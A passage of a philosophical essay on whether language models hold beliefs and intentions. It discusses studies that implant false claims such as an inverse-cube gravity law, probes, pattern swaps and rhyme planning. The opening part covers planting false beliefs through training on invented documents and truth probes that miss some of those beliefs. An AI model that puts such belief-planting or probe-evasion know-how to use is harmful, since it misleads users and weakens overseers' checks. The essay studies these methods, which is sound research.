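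The two successful methods gave different results when the experimenters challenged the claim. In one test, they warned the model that its recent training had included something false and told it to rely on common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often abandoned it, while models that had trained on the documents usually didn't. Making a different model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer before answering had no consistent effect either.

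This is much like altering Joan's belief about the umbrella and watching where she goes. The effects are more varied than the freezing and avoidance of the mice with false memories. But training changes the network in so many places at once that the experiment doesn't identify which state causes these effects.

Ordinary truth probes generally classed the implanted claims as true and the correct ones as false, whether the implanted claims came from documents or from a prompt. But models often abandoned the prompted claims under pressure, so probe results are evidently not enough to establish a lasting belief.

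Slocum and colleagues then used a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 topics they had left alone, and tested probes on each topic after training them on the other 59. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may not have disbelieved even the claims that the probes detected. For example, the invented documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

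Resisting four rounds of correct argument also probably doesn't make a state more like a belief, since beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence. The prompted models backed down, which Slocum and colleagues take to show that their underlying belief had never changed. This is plausible, since one paragraph had to compete with everything in the original training. But a model may drop a false claim only because it tends to agree with whoever is arguing, or keep it however good the arguments are. A better test would compare how models respond to good arguments and to equally forceful bad ones.

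*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests training a model to treat whatever facts appear in its prompt as true. This works better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still gives in to push-back more than models that were each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

A belief should be available for many projects and combine with other states to produce new conclusions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested Anthropic's models for both properties. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated how small changes in the model's internal activity would affect its chance of producing that word, then or later, averaged over a thousand passages. This gave them a pattern of activity for each word. When the pattern for "spider" is strong, the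 model is ready to use the word if it becomes relevant.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps changed the answer as predicted in 70 per cent of 50 similar questions, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier stage of the calculation than swapping the numbers did. This suggests that the model identified the animal first, and that the swap did not work only because the "spider" pattern already contained some of the pattern for "8".

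Gurnee and colleagues also tested the same swap on several questions. When they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer 76 times, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. Most failures came when the original pattern was weak. In Millikan's terms, the successful cases look like one representation with several consumers.

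Their results also show that a probe can pick up much that the model hardly uses. For 90 questions that needed an unspoken middle step, they built a more ordinary probe for that step and divided what it detected into two parts. The part that matched the word patterns made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the whole, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the word patterns fixed.

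Stich's distinction between beliefs and closed-off information has a close parallel here. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked to name a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Some part of the model was still using the information that the passage was Spanish, but this information didn't reach its answers. The results were much the same for the other seven passages.

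When the researchers inserted the pattern for "lightning" into a question about whether the model could detect an implanted thought, the word appeared only where the model had to name the thought. The pattern acted more like an ability to report something than an order to say it, even though the researchers had found these patterns by looking for impulses to write certain words.

However, the method mostly finds single words, and the word "spider" isn't a belief that the animal is a spider, so the method doesn't meet Chalmers's challenge. Most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

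### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence for something like an intention comes from rhyming verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Components associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line, rather than only when it reached the end and needed a rhyme.

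When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" component at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words in the middle of the line changed too. The same kind of change anywhere else did not affect the ending. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and 70 per cent of the time the line ended with the inserted word. But they found components for a planned word in only about half the poems they studied, and they estimate that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

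Gurnee and colleagues found the same thing in a later model using their own method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was going to end a line with "the coming fight". When they replaced the planned word "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead, so the planned word had affected the word before it.

How common this is depends on what counts as planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) examines 23 openly available models, using 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions. Across the whole range of models, adding a suitable pattern to a model's activity could change both the word it was heading for and the words that led there. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if one representation helps cause both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it, as when a state for "accountant" makes the model write "an" and not "a". By this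 standard, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. The two findings are compatible, because a model may write towards a word that researchers supply even if it seldom selects one without that intervention.

Bratman held that an intention settles what to do, leaves further things to work out, and rules out conflicting plans. The "rabbit" state partly fits this account, since it led the model to write a comparison that could end in "rabbit". But "habit" was also active at the line break, so the model doesn't seem to have settled on a word at that point.

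The state might be an intention or only a forecast. A model writes by predicting words, so "rabbit" might be a prediction of how the line will end that helps bring that ending about. Millikan thought human intentions both describe and direct, so the state could be both. One test would be to force an awkward word into the middle of the line. The state would be functioning as an intention if the model found another route to "rabbit", but would look more like a forecast if the model switched to whatever ending had become most likely.

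The planning in the rhyme experiments lasts only until the end of a line, so those experiments can't show how a system would handle a plan for a longer task. When a system repairs a large program, it may write out a plan and reread it before each new step. The file then serves some of the functions that Joan's memory serves when she intends to spend August at sea. Finishing a long task is evidence that something keeps the steps in order, but that could be an inner commitment, the file, or a fresh calculation at each step of what it makes sense to do next. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing or deleting the plan halfway through, or by offering the system an attractive task that conflicts with it.

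### Beliefs, desires and unstable answers

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, divides the question about beliefs and desires into whether models have internal representations and whether they have robust dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for internal representations is strong, but they are less sure about the dispositions. On some theories, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains its behaviour, and on others it needs inner representations that guide action in the right way. Both kinds of theory require the model's outputs to be stable enough for us to explain them as promoting goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find the way models play games suggestive, but they conclude that the data are not decisive.

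Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common objection that a language model can't believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. They argue that this confuses a system's goal with its way of achieving it. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, which included tracking the truth. A teleosemanticist can accept this reply if training preserved a state *because* it tracked the truth, since a proper function can be a means to something else, as the heart's is.

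Unstable answers are a more serious problem. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to treat gravity as an inverse cube law, and it used that law to solve physics problems. But when they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Schwitzgebel could say that the model only partly fits the pattern for believing, like Joan when she keeps looking for milk that she says has run out. For Joan, however, such cases are exceptions among many steady beliefs about kitchens and streets. We need to know how often a model's answers conflict in this way before we can say that these cases are exceptions for it too.

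Models can also have trouble using a fact in more than one direction. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. People have some trouble with this too, and someone might know the name of a film star's mother without recognising it in a list. But the gap suggests that the model's knowledge may depend on the order of the names in its training text.

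### The model or the character?

Even if a chatbot's answers were perfectly stable, the beliefs might belong to a character it plays. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that we should think of a chatbot as playing a part. They imagine a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier replies. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it seems never to have had one particular object in mind.

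Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the pattern for "soccer" was strong, and when they swapped it for the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". This shows that the model had a choice in place at that moment, but it doesn't settle Shanahan's doubt, which is about whether a choice exists during the nineteen questions before.

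An actor who plays a flat-earther still has her own beliefs, and some of the new evidence suggests something similar about models. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. After training, reactions that suit the assistant, such as concern about safety, appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. When the trained model played a character other than Claude, its activity included the pattern for "fictional". The model evidently distinguishes the assistant from other characters. But the assistant could itself be a part that training has made the model play nearly all the time.

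Teleosemantics suggests looking at which systems use the state. Suppose researchers implant the false claim about cakes and then have the model write a scene in which an expert baker corrects a beginner. If the baker recommends 450°F, the model is using the implanted information to decide what an expert would know, and the belief is better attributed to the model than to the assistant. If only the assistant's own answers change, the belief belongs to the assistant character, if a character can have beliefs. In that case, the state's consumer would be whatever produces the assistant's replies, which is neither the whole model nor a separate organism. This would be awkward for Millikan, although she already allows that a consumer can be part of a larger system.

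The table applies the conditions for belief, and two for intention, to the states researchers have tested. "Met" means that at least one state in at least one model meets the condition.

| Condition | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A later part of the system uses the information | Met | Altering the Othello board or the spider alters what follows |
| Describes without also giving an order | Met | "France" leads to different answers to different questions |
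| Available for many projects | Met | The false claim about cakes affects both code and budgets |
| Combines with other states in inference | Met | Models reach answers through unspoken steps, at least in short chains |
| Changes in response to evidence | Unknown | Experiments haven't separated good arguments from mere pressure |
| Has parts that recombine | Unknown | One country can replace another, but some stored facts work in only one direction |
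| Survives a change of wording or task | Unmet | The same model uses the false law of gravity and rejects it |
| Has the job of matching the world, not only text | Unknown | This depends on what training rewarded |
| Intention: guides steps towards a result | Met | A planned rhyme changes the words before it |
| Intention: settles what to do over time | Unknown | The experiments on rhymes end with the line |
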